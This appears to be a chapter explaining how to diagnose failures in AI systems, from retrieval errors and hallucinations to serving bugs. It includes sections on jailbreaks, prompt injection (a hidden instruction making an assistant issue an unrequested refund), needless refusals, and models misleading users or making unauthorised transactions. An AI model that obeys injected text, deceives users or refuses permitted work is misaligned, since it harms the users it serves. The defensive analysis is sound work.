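| BM25, GPT-4 | 74.0 | 61.4 | 30.3 | 8.7 |
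| E5-Mistral, GPT-4 | 83.5 | 60.4 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| BM25, Llama3-8B | 74.0 | 54.9 | 37.4 | 9.8 |
| E5-Mistral, Llama3-8B | 83.5 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 6.6 |

Changing the retriever barely affected context utilisation, which suggests that the tool separates the two parts. With better retrieval, the models made up fewer claims but took slightly more wrong claims from passages. About 85% of GPT-4's wrong claims came from retrieved text when it used the better retriever. This figure overstates the harm, because a claim counts as wrong whenever the reference answer doesn't support it, even if it is a true extra detail.

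Newer work by Leung and colleagues divides errors more finely, using a tool that assigns each one to chunking, retrieval, reranking or the model. Their test system gave 832 wrong answers to 3,108 questions on subjects such as finance, law and medicine. The tool attributed 239 to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to the model. It classified only 34 mainly as fabrication, compared with 178 as misinterpretation of what the model had received.

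These labels are unreliable for individual cases. On 377 errors that human annotators also labeled, the tool's label matched theirs only 58% of the time, and it attributed errors to the model more often than they did. The repair that followed is better evidence for the labels. The researchers cut the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the model, and the number of wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors attributed to the three stages before the model fell from 560 to 246, while those attributed to the model hardly changed. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

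Diagnosis is harder when an agent searches, reads the results and searches again. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted faults in known rounds of such searches and tested whether several methods could find them. A method based on which evidence was missing located 91% of the faults in the first round but none in the second or third, because it picked the first round in 96% of all failures. For faults in the later rounds, a language model that judged the trace and a test that tried repairs each identified the correct round only 25% to 48% of the time.

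### Does the model answer correctly when given the passage?

The next test bypasses retrieval. The engineer sends the model the customer's question with the current returns policy as the only passage, perhaps 20 times. If every answer is "30 days", the model can extract the correct period from the page, and the cause is retrieval or the other passages that accompanied the page. If "60 days" still appears, retrieval can't be the only cause, and the engineer then checks the wording of the page, the system prompt and the model itself.

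When the model answers correctly from the page alone but incorrectly when other passages are included, the engineer can add those passages back one at a time. With Tian and colleagues' tool, a user can instead remove a suspect passage and have the model answer again. If the model is correct much more often over repeated runs without the passage, that is evidence that the passage caused the failure.

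Some models fail this test by declining to answer even though the passage contains the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models on supplied evidence without a retriever, found that one large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, declined to answer 12% of answerable questions. The benchmark also includes sources that contradict each other, as the shop's old and new policy pages do. Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction in every such task, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the others.

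A single misleading page is a harder case. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* took a passage with the right answer, replaced that answer with a plausible wrong one and put the passage among four that did not contain the answer. It counted only declining to answer as correct. According to a summary of related work in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. This is unsurprising, since a model that receives only the shop's old page has nothing to compare it with, and the shop would do better to remove old pages than to rewrite the prompt.

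### Does the right answer ever appear without documents?

The engineer can also remove all the documents and ask the question repeatedly. This works best for public facts that the model could have learned in training, such as which company made a pair of headphones. If the model names the right company in 6 of 20 runs, it probably learned something about the answer but doesn't produce it reliably, and changing the wording or the sampling might help. If it is right in nearly every run without the documents but wrong with them, something in the documents is causing the error.

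If the right answer never appears in 20 runs, the model gives it less than about 14% of the time, by the same calculation as for rare failures. The model may lack the fact or have learned a false one. In either case, supplying a reliable document is more likely to help than rewording the question.

The engineer has to allow for guessing. A model with no relevant information will still get about half of its yes-or-no questions right. It may also answer "30 days" for a shop that was not in its training data, because many shops allow 30 days for returns. If the model gives the right answer about a private policy without being shown the documents, that is therefore no evidence that it learned the policy in training.

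### Semantic entropy

Often nobody knows the right answer in advance, but the spread of the answers is still informative. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and others at the University of Oxford published a way to measure it in *Nature*, under the title *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method samples several answers to one question and groups them by meaning, so that "It came out in 2021" and "The launch year was 2021" belong together. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of uncertainty. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

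*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

For example, a model answers ten times when asked in what year a headphone model came out. Seven answers mean 2021, two mean 2022 and one means 2019. The entropy is

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80.

Entropy is measured here in nats because the calculation uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If the answers weren't grouped by meaning, ten different wordings of "2021" would also score 2.30, even though the model had given the same answer every time.

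If all ten answers have the same meaning, they form one group with a share of 1, and because ln 1 is zero, the entropy is zero whether the answer is true or false. The shop's assistant would also score zero if it kept repeating the old policy page. A score of 0.80 doesn't identify the right answer either, since it would be the same if the launch year were really 2019. Low entropy therefore rules out random invention but not a learned falsehood or a bad document. Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that the method does not catch consistent mistakes.

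Sampling ten answers to every question also takes a lot of computation. Oxford researchers later developed semantic entropy probes, which need less. The Decoder describes them in *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations*. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from a model's internal numbers as it runs, in this case how uncertain the model's answer is. This avoids most of the extra computation, but a probe that predicts semantic entropy will still tend to miss falsehoods that the model repeats consistently.

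### Does the model still answer when it can't know?

Removing a necessary input shows whether a model notices that the input is missing. OpenAI deleted all the images from a set of chart questions in CharXiv, a test of image understanding. Its announcement of GPT-5 reports that an earlier model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) rounds this to 87% and gives 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. It also reports a test in which the web browser the model needed did not work. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives figures for the next two versions.

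| Model | Answered despite missing image | Misled the user about broken browser |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, strict answer format | 89% | 9% for both formats combined |
| GPT-5.2, lenient answer format | 54% | |

OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 in training for admitting that it could not do a task, including tasks from which the company had removed important content. The low 9% figure therefore shows that training can change this behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of missing input. The improvement did not last through the next two versions, at least for images. The two system cards describe their scoring slightly differently, so comparisons within one card are safer than comparisons between them.

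OpenAI found that part of GPT-5.2's high rate of answering questions about missing images came from prompts with strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left no room to say that the image was missing. But strict instructions don't fully explain the rate, because GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time under lenient instructions, while GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time under both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations, the next reasoning model sought much less context than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information might be missing.

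The shop can run a similar test by deleting the returns policy from the model's input. If the assistant still gives a return period, its earlier correct answers are weak evidence that it was using the page. The engineer can then supply a page with an unusual figure, such as 37 days. If the assistant answers "37 days", it uses the page when one is supplied and guesses only when the page is missing, so it needs a way to decline. If it answers "30 days", it is ignoring the page. The engineer should also check whether the software requires the assistant to give a number. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* uses a required format with a field that the model sets to "answer" or "abstain", so the format never forces it to guess.

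### A mechanism inside the model

All these tests compare inputs with outputs. Interpretability research examines the calculations in between, and can help explain why a model declines one question but invents an answer to a similar one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a partial copy of it from 30 million features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used the copy to trace which features influenced an answer, then changed those features in the original model to test the explanation.

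When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said that it could not find a sports figure of that name. A group of "can't answer" features was active, and these seem to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the researchers asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

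The researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin. Haiku stopped declining to answer and named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words that suggested uncertainty. These interventions are much better evidence than the tracing alone because they changed what Haiku itself did, while the tracing shows only how the copy works.

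The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, which partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

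In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing. By changing these signals, they could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that familiarity explains every hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by far more than they vary in normal use, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even so, the finding suggests a way to test a model without access to its internals. An investigator can ask for the same kind of fact about a famous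 person, an obscure person and an invented one. If the model makes things up only about the famous person, misplaced familiarity is a plausible cause.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) also applied this kind of tracing to retrieval in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. They mapped how information from retrieved passages flows through a model as it answers, and used the shape of these maps to detect errors. The model made fewer errors when they strengthened the influence of evidence relevant to the question. Such tracing could eventually show why a model misreads a page it was given, which the test with a single passage can't do.

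### Probes that detect hallucinations

Tracing an answer takes too much work to be a good way to monitor thousands of them, but a probe can check each answer as the model writes it. Researchers have increasingly trained probes on whether statements are true or supported rather than on how much the model's answers vary. Such a probe could in principle detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time, which semantic entropy can't do. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model that looked up names, citations and other specifics online to label the training data for one set of probes.

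*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes on long answers. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a hallucinated item higher than one that is not hallucinated, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple probes scored above 0.85, and probes that also made small adjustments to the model scored above 0.89. A method based on the entropy of the model's output scored at most about 0.74. The entropy method reached 0.94 for one model on short trivia questions, so the advantage of probes is greatest for long answers.

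Even the better probes produce many false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 10% of sound items, they caught about two-thirds of the hallucinated ones. In a long answer with 90 sound items and 10 hallucinated ones, such a probe would flag about 9 sound items and 7 hallucinated ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. It would be useful for choosing which statements a person should check, but not for deleting statements automatically.

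Performance also depends heavily on the material. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) tested a probe that reads the internal activity of a separate observer model to detect statements that a source text does not support. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of errors it catches, was 0.98 out of 1 on news summaries. On a set of artificial contradictions, it scored only 0.70 with the same observer model and 0.84 with a larger one. Because the observer model is separate, a company like the shop could use this method even though it can't see inside the model it rents. It would first have to test the probe on its own policy pages and replies.

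Developers have begun to use probes in training as well as detection. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes one probe that finds the names and other specifics in an answer, another that classifies each as hallucinated or not, and two more that score the model's attempts to correct or retract its mistakes. A model rewarded for scoring well on a probe may learn to avoid being flagged without becoming more accurate. Developers who train a model this way therefore need to measure the remaining errors by another method, such as checking a sample of statements against outside sources.

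## When safety measures fail: jailbreaks, injected instructions and needless refusals

Developers train models and install filters to prevent certain outputs and actions. These measures can fail in three ways that people often confuse. In the shop, they might look like this:

- A customer gets the assistant to write a threatening letter to her neighbour, which its safety training should have made it refuse. This is a jailbreak.
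- The assistant reads a supplier's product page and obeys a sentence hidden there, starting a refund that no customer asked for. This is a prompt injection.
- A customer asks how to dispose of a swollen headphone battery, and the assistant declines because batteries can catch fire. This is a needless refusal, or over-refusal.

An investigator can tell a jailbreak from an injection by checking the trace for the source of the instruction. In a jailbreak, the instruction comes from the user and the output is harmful. In an injection, it comes from someone else, the user is often the victim, and the action may be ordinary. For example, training an assistant to refuse threats would not stop an injected instruction from triggering an unwanted refund, because refunds are part of its job. Published rates can group the two kinds of attack together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance,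 also applies the term "prompt injection" to users who try to override the operator's instructions.

### Why models give in to users

*Jailbroken* (2023) traced jailbreaks to two features of training: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because developers train a model to be helpful as well as safe and penalise it for refusing harmless requests, so a prompt that draws strongly on the helpfulness training can override the safety training. Generalisation is mismatched because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a kind of request that it was never trained to refuse.

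If the objectives simply compete, a more cautious model should have fewer jailbreaks but more needless refusals. If the main problem is that safety training covers too few kinds of input, training on more kinds should reduce jailbreaks without adding needless refusals.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, found that giving safety feedback more weight often makes models refuse more and help less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar effect from a system prompt. Anthropic turned off its filters and tested its models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about sensitive subjects. In each cell of the table, the arrow runs from the result for the model alone to the result with the safety instructions from Anthropic's own chat product.

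| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |

The instructions made both models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests, as expected from competing objectives. With the instructions in place, the newer model was as safe as the older one and refused about 40% fewer harmless requests. There is a trade-off for a given model, but developers can improve it.

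Other results support the coverage explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found that safety training held up less well on inputs further from its examples. OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers, then tested it against quite different ones not used in training. Astra still did better than earlier models and also refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts in cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from wider coverage.

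### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed another cause in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

Researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, that had no safety training. The models produced harmful replies 68.6% and 85.4% of the time, respectively. When the researchers made every reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0% without any retraining. The models had learned in pretraining that text opening with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin its replies with a refusal.

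To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared versions with and without safety training, token by token, on harmful replies. They used the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

Here *p* is the probability that the safety-trained version gives a token, *q* is the probability from the other version, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply, one of which begins a refusal. If the safety-trained version gives the refusal 98% and the other version gives it 10%, *D* is about 2.16. If the versions give some later token 60% and 58%, *D* is only about 0.0008. In the real models, *D* was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. If a reply gets past its opening without a refusal, the safety training does little to stop the rest.

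Safety training mostly teaches models to open with a refusal because little in it discourages this shortcut. People normally refuse at the start, so the examples they write for models do too, and hardly any begin a harmful answer and then turn back. When developers later reward the model's own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its earlier probabilities, which favours changing only a few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse, which often made the models harder to jailbreak.

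*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that a reply's opening words are only part of the problem. It attributes the shortcut to models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, and finds weaknesses even after a refusal has begun. Anthropic observed something similar when testing Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. The model sometimes refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, for example declining to state a drug dose but describing how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged drug use. Still, an investigator who checks only whether a reply starts with a refusal would miss this kind of failure.

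*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it answers. The largest changes in the model's probabilities then occur around its decision instead of at the first token. When the researchers reversed the decision, the safety of the reply shifted accordingly, which is good evidence that the decision matters. A wrong assessment can therefore still lead to a harmful reply, although the training also made the rest of the reply more robust. Many leading models now reason before they reply, so measurements on small models from 2024 may not describe them well.

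### Why prompt injection is a design problem

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared injected instructions with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the supplier's page as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them.

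When an injected instruction led the shop's system to issue a refund, retrieval fetched a relevant page, the model followed an instruction in its input, and the payment program carried out a valid request. Each part did roughly what it was built to do, so many people call prompt injection a design problem. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with powers that an outsider can trick it into using. He thinks developers may never fully prevent this and advises them to limit the damage.

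Training can teach a model to give less weight to instructions in documents. In OpenAI's internal tests, adversarial training helped raise the share of injection attempts that the model resisted from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures by a factor of about 18. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 tries per scenario succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor. On a nearly identical benchmark, Anthropic reported attack success rates against Fable 5.1 of 0.1% with one try and 1.0% with 15.

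Even a 0.1% success rate can be too high, because attackers can easily repeat an attack. An email that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will, on average, hijack one assistant if the attacker sends it to 1,000 inboxes. Success rates also depend heavily on the attacker. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's other tests. The safeguards were probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions. For web browsing, they also included a filter on the agent's actions.

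| Task | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Writing code, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% |

The coding attackers had trained on the same scenarios and got 200 attempts at each, more help than a real attacker would usually have. The figures date from September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since announced a newer model. The results show that training and filters greatly reduce successful injections, but that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

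Limits on what the model can do still apply after an injection succeeds. David C recommends that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. The shop's assistant could then read a supplier's page but couldn't start a refund while doing so. An ordinary program could also reject any refund on an order more than 30 days old, whatever the model outputs. Hidden text can't override that check, because the program never reads the page. With these limits, the assistant can do less, and an injected instruction could still trigger any action that the rules allow.

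An instruction to ask permission is a weaker limit. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when they must get the user's approval. In workplace tests that used ambiguous tasks rather than injected instructions, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Some unauthorised transactions still went through because the policy works only when the model follows it. If the payment program required the user's approval, the limit would not depend on the model.

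### Finding the layer that failed

When a forbidden output reaches a user or a forbidden action goes through, several layers may have failed. An engineer can use the trace to test each one separately.

| Layer | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Send it the recorded input many times with the filters off | It writes the forbidden text or requests the forbidden action |
| Filter | Give it the recorded text without running the model | It passes harmful text or blocks harmless text |
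| Permissions | Have an ordinary test program request the same action | The action goes through when it should not |

To test for a suspected injection, the engineer also reruns the task without the hidden instruction, just as they would rerun it without a suspect retrieved passage. The trace must record which model wrote each reply, because some filters pass a request to another model instead of blocking it.

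In Anthropic's coding tests, 56.87% of the stronger attacker's attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A cybersecurity filter had sent about 64% of the requests to that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so retraining Fable 5.1 would not have prevented any of the observed failures.

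These results don't show whether Fable 5.1 would have resisted the redirected attacks, because the requests that the filter let through may have been easier to resist. A better test would send the redirected requests to Fable 5.1 with the filter off. The older model isn't always weaker, since attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded at similarly low rates against both models. The problem in the coding tests arose because the filter redirected suspicious requests to a model that was vulnerable to those particular attacks.

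The same tests apply to needless refusals. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test. The model in general use also has filters, which block some harmless requests. Anthropic says it knowingly accepts this to keep a "safety margin" around harmful requests. When it launched the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. A biologist would see this as a needless refusal, but the filter was working as Anthropic intended, so the remedy was to change the policy or build a more precise filter.

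Outside testers also had to distinguish the model from its filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that an older model answered about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's evaluation of Fable 5. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The first set measures the product a customer gets, and the second shows how much the filters limit a customer who needs Fable 5 itself.

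### Why a good filter raises so many false alarms

Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If 100 of every million requests are harmful, the filter catches 99 of them but also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so only about 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*),

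where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Because *h* is tiny, *f* matters much more than *c*. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more harmful request per million. Halving the false-alarm rate would spare about 2,500 harmless users. For half the flags to be right, the filter could flag only about one harmless request in 10,000.

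A test set can hide this if half of its requests are harmful, because more than 99% of the same filter's flags will then be right. An operator therefore needs to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, which consists mostly of harmless requests. Anthropic reports that its first generation of a newer type of filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. That would mean about 3,800 extra refusals per million harmless queries.

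Whether this is acceptable depends on what is at stake and what happens after a flag. A few thousand needless refusals may be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent rude language. A flag that triggers a second, more careful check does less harm than one that closes a customer's account. An investigator should not treat a flag as proof of misuse, since about 98% of the flagged users in this example did nothing wrong.

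### Counting jailbreaks that produce nothing useful

Jailbreak counts also include false alarms. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, found that many outputs that automatic evaluators scored as successful jailbreaks were hallucinations. The model seemed to comply, but its output contained invented facts, was off topic or made no sense. Human experts reviewed 200 outputs and judged 90 harmful. The table compares the experts' judgements with those of three evaluators. Mei and colleagues built the last one to check whether an output would work.

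| Evaluator | Scored as successes | Of these, genuinely harmful | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95 | 40 | 50 |
| HarmBench | 110 | 70 | 20 |
| BabyBLUE | 79 | 68 | 22 |

AdvBench's total of 95 is the closest to the experts' 90, but only because its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. It misclassified 105 of the 200 outputs. A plausible success rate is therefore no evidence that an evaluator classifies individual outputs correctly. An investigator who used AdvBench's 95 cases to study the causes of jailbreaks would mostly be studying useless text.

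A model's failure to refuse a harmful request matters even when its answer is useless, because a more capable model that failed in the same way might have answered correctly. Testers should therefore record separately whether the model tried to comply and whether the result would help someone do harm. More safety training could reduce attempts to comply, while a fall in harmful results might only mean that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

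In 2026 a researcher presented outputs as evidence of a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the traces could check which model wrote the outputs, and an outside expert could judge whether they were useful. Anthropic now grades jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them.

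## When behaviour changes after an update

Suppose the shop's assistant has answered questions about returns well for months, but since last Tuesday it has contradicted itself and forgotten what customers told it. Nobody at the shop remembers changing anything. An engineer should first rule out run-to-run variation by taking questions from traces recorded before Tuesday and rerunning each one several times. If the old questions still get good answers, customers may be asking harder ones. If the success rate has fallen, something in the system has probably changed.

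| What may have changed | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The shop's system prompt, documents or tools | Restore last week's version |
| Product settings, such as how long the model reasons before it replies | Set them to their old values |
| Model weights | Request the earlier version of the model, if the provider still offers it |
| Serving software | Send the same input to the same model through another company that hosts it |
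| Hardware | Compare failure rates between types of chip, which usually only the provider can do |

An engineer should reverse one change at a time and rerun the same questions after each, but the results can mislead when changes interact. Suppose a shop shortened its assistant's system prompt in the same week that the provider updated the model, and the assistant fails 2% of the time with either change alone but 20% of the time with both. Reversing either change brings failures back to 2%, so an engineer who starts with the prompt will blame the prompt. If each change alone causes 20% failures, reversing one may make little difference, and the engineer may wrongly rule it out. Testing all four combinations distinguishes these cases, but ten changes would have 1,024 combinations.

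When there are too many changes to reverse, an engineer can narrow the search by comparing affected users with unaffected ones. If only customers who use the shop's phone app get bad replies, the app probably does something differently. But these customers may also ask different questions, so the engineer should send identical questions through the app and the website before blaming the app.

### Detecting changes in a rented model

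A company that rents a model often can't tell when the provider has changed something. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses programs send model requests to, at ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token from each endpoint and recorded the probabilities that came with it. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities doesn't mean that answers got worse, so these figures don't measure how often updates cause failures.

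Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's text. It searches for inputs where the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities, because a low temperature magnifies small differences between them. For example, if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, a temperature of 0.01 turns these into about 88% and 12%. If a small update swaps the two original probabilities, the first token falls from 88% to 12%, which a few dozen requests will reveal. The test costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

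These near-ties differ between models, so a tester may have to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint. The shop could do something similar with 50 questions about returns that it knows the answers to. This test would be less sensitive to small changes, but it would measure whether the answers had become worse, which is what the shop needs to know.

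The engineer should also check the provider's status page. On 27 October 2026, for example, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into a problem affecting three of its developer interfaces. The first notice gave no cause, but a customer whose results had suddenly worsened would have had good reason to wait before rewriting a prompt.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

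In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. The company began investigating in late August, after the complaints became more frequent, and found three bugs in the software and settings it uses to serve its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the bugs in unusual detail.

| Bug | When it was active | Models | Visible signs |
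|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; the fix began on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Generally worse replies |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| Likely tokens dropped | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 | Inconsistent from one request to the next |

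The first bug began on 5 August, when the routing software started sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and these servers were for an upcoming version that accepted a million tokens. At first the bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The postmortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse replies to short requests.

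About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first. One programmer could therefore get bad replies all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing wrong. An average misrouting rate of 0.8% doesn't show how badly individual users were affected, because a small share of all requests can be most of one person's requests.

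The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to its TPUs, chips designed by Google. A change meant to make the software faster occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug affected how the software picked from the most likely tokens. Before it samples, Claude's software ranks the possible tokens by probability and keeps only the top ones, stopping when their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. This excludes the many very unlikely tokens, which could produce nonsense. Ranking takes time because Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more, so the probabilities are on different chips. On TPUs, the company therefore used a faster, approximate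 method to find the most likely tokens. It expected the method to make mistakes only with very unlikely tokens.

In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. It later traced the problem to rounding, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which hold more digits. If one step compares 0.412 with 0.411 while another rounds both to 0.41, the two steps can rank the tokens differently, and the most probable token can be dropped. In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a fix for the rounding and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate method, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

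A dropped token can reverse an answer even when the model is working correctly. If a model answering a question about a returns policy gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1, and the software discards "No", the reply will start with "Yes". An investigator who looked only at the reply would probably conclude that the model lacked information about the policy.

This bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug's behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5. The evidence is much weaker for Opus 3, where the company relied on user reports compatible with the bug, and for Sonnet 4, where it never reproduced the bug but also reversed the change as a precaution. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method,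 which it found was no longer much slower.

### Why the overlap misled investigators

All three bugs may have affected Sonnet 4 in the last days of August, but with different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates. Together, the complaints looked like random decline with no obvious single cause. Overlapping bugs also make a successful repair hard to recognise. When Anthropic fixed the second bug on 2 September, Sonnet 4 users stopped getting stray Thai characters, but the routing bug was still giving some of them bad replies. Someone who looked only at total complaints could have concluded that the repair had failed. Counting each symptom separately avoids this mistake.

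Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine. The change had exposed more people to a fault that was already more than three weeks old. When a change coincides with a decline, investigators should therefore consider whether it caused the fault or exposed more people to an older one.

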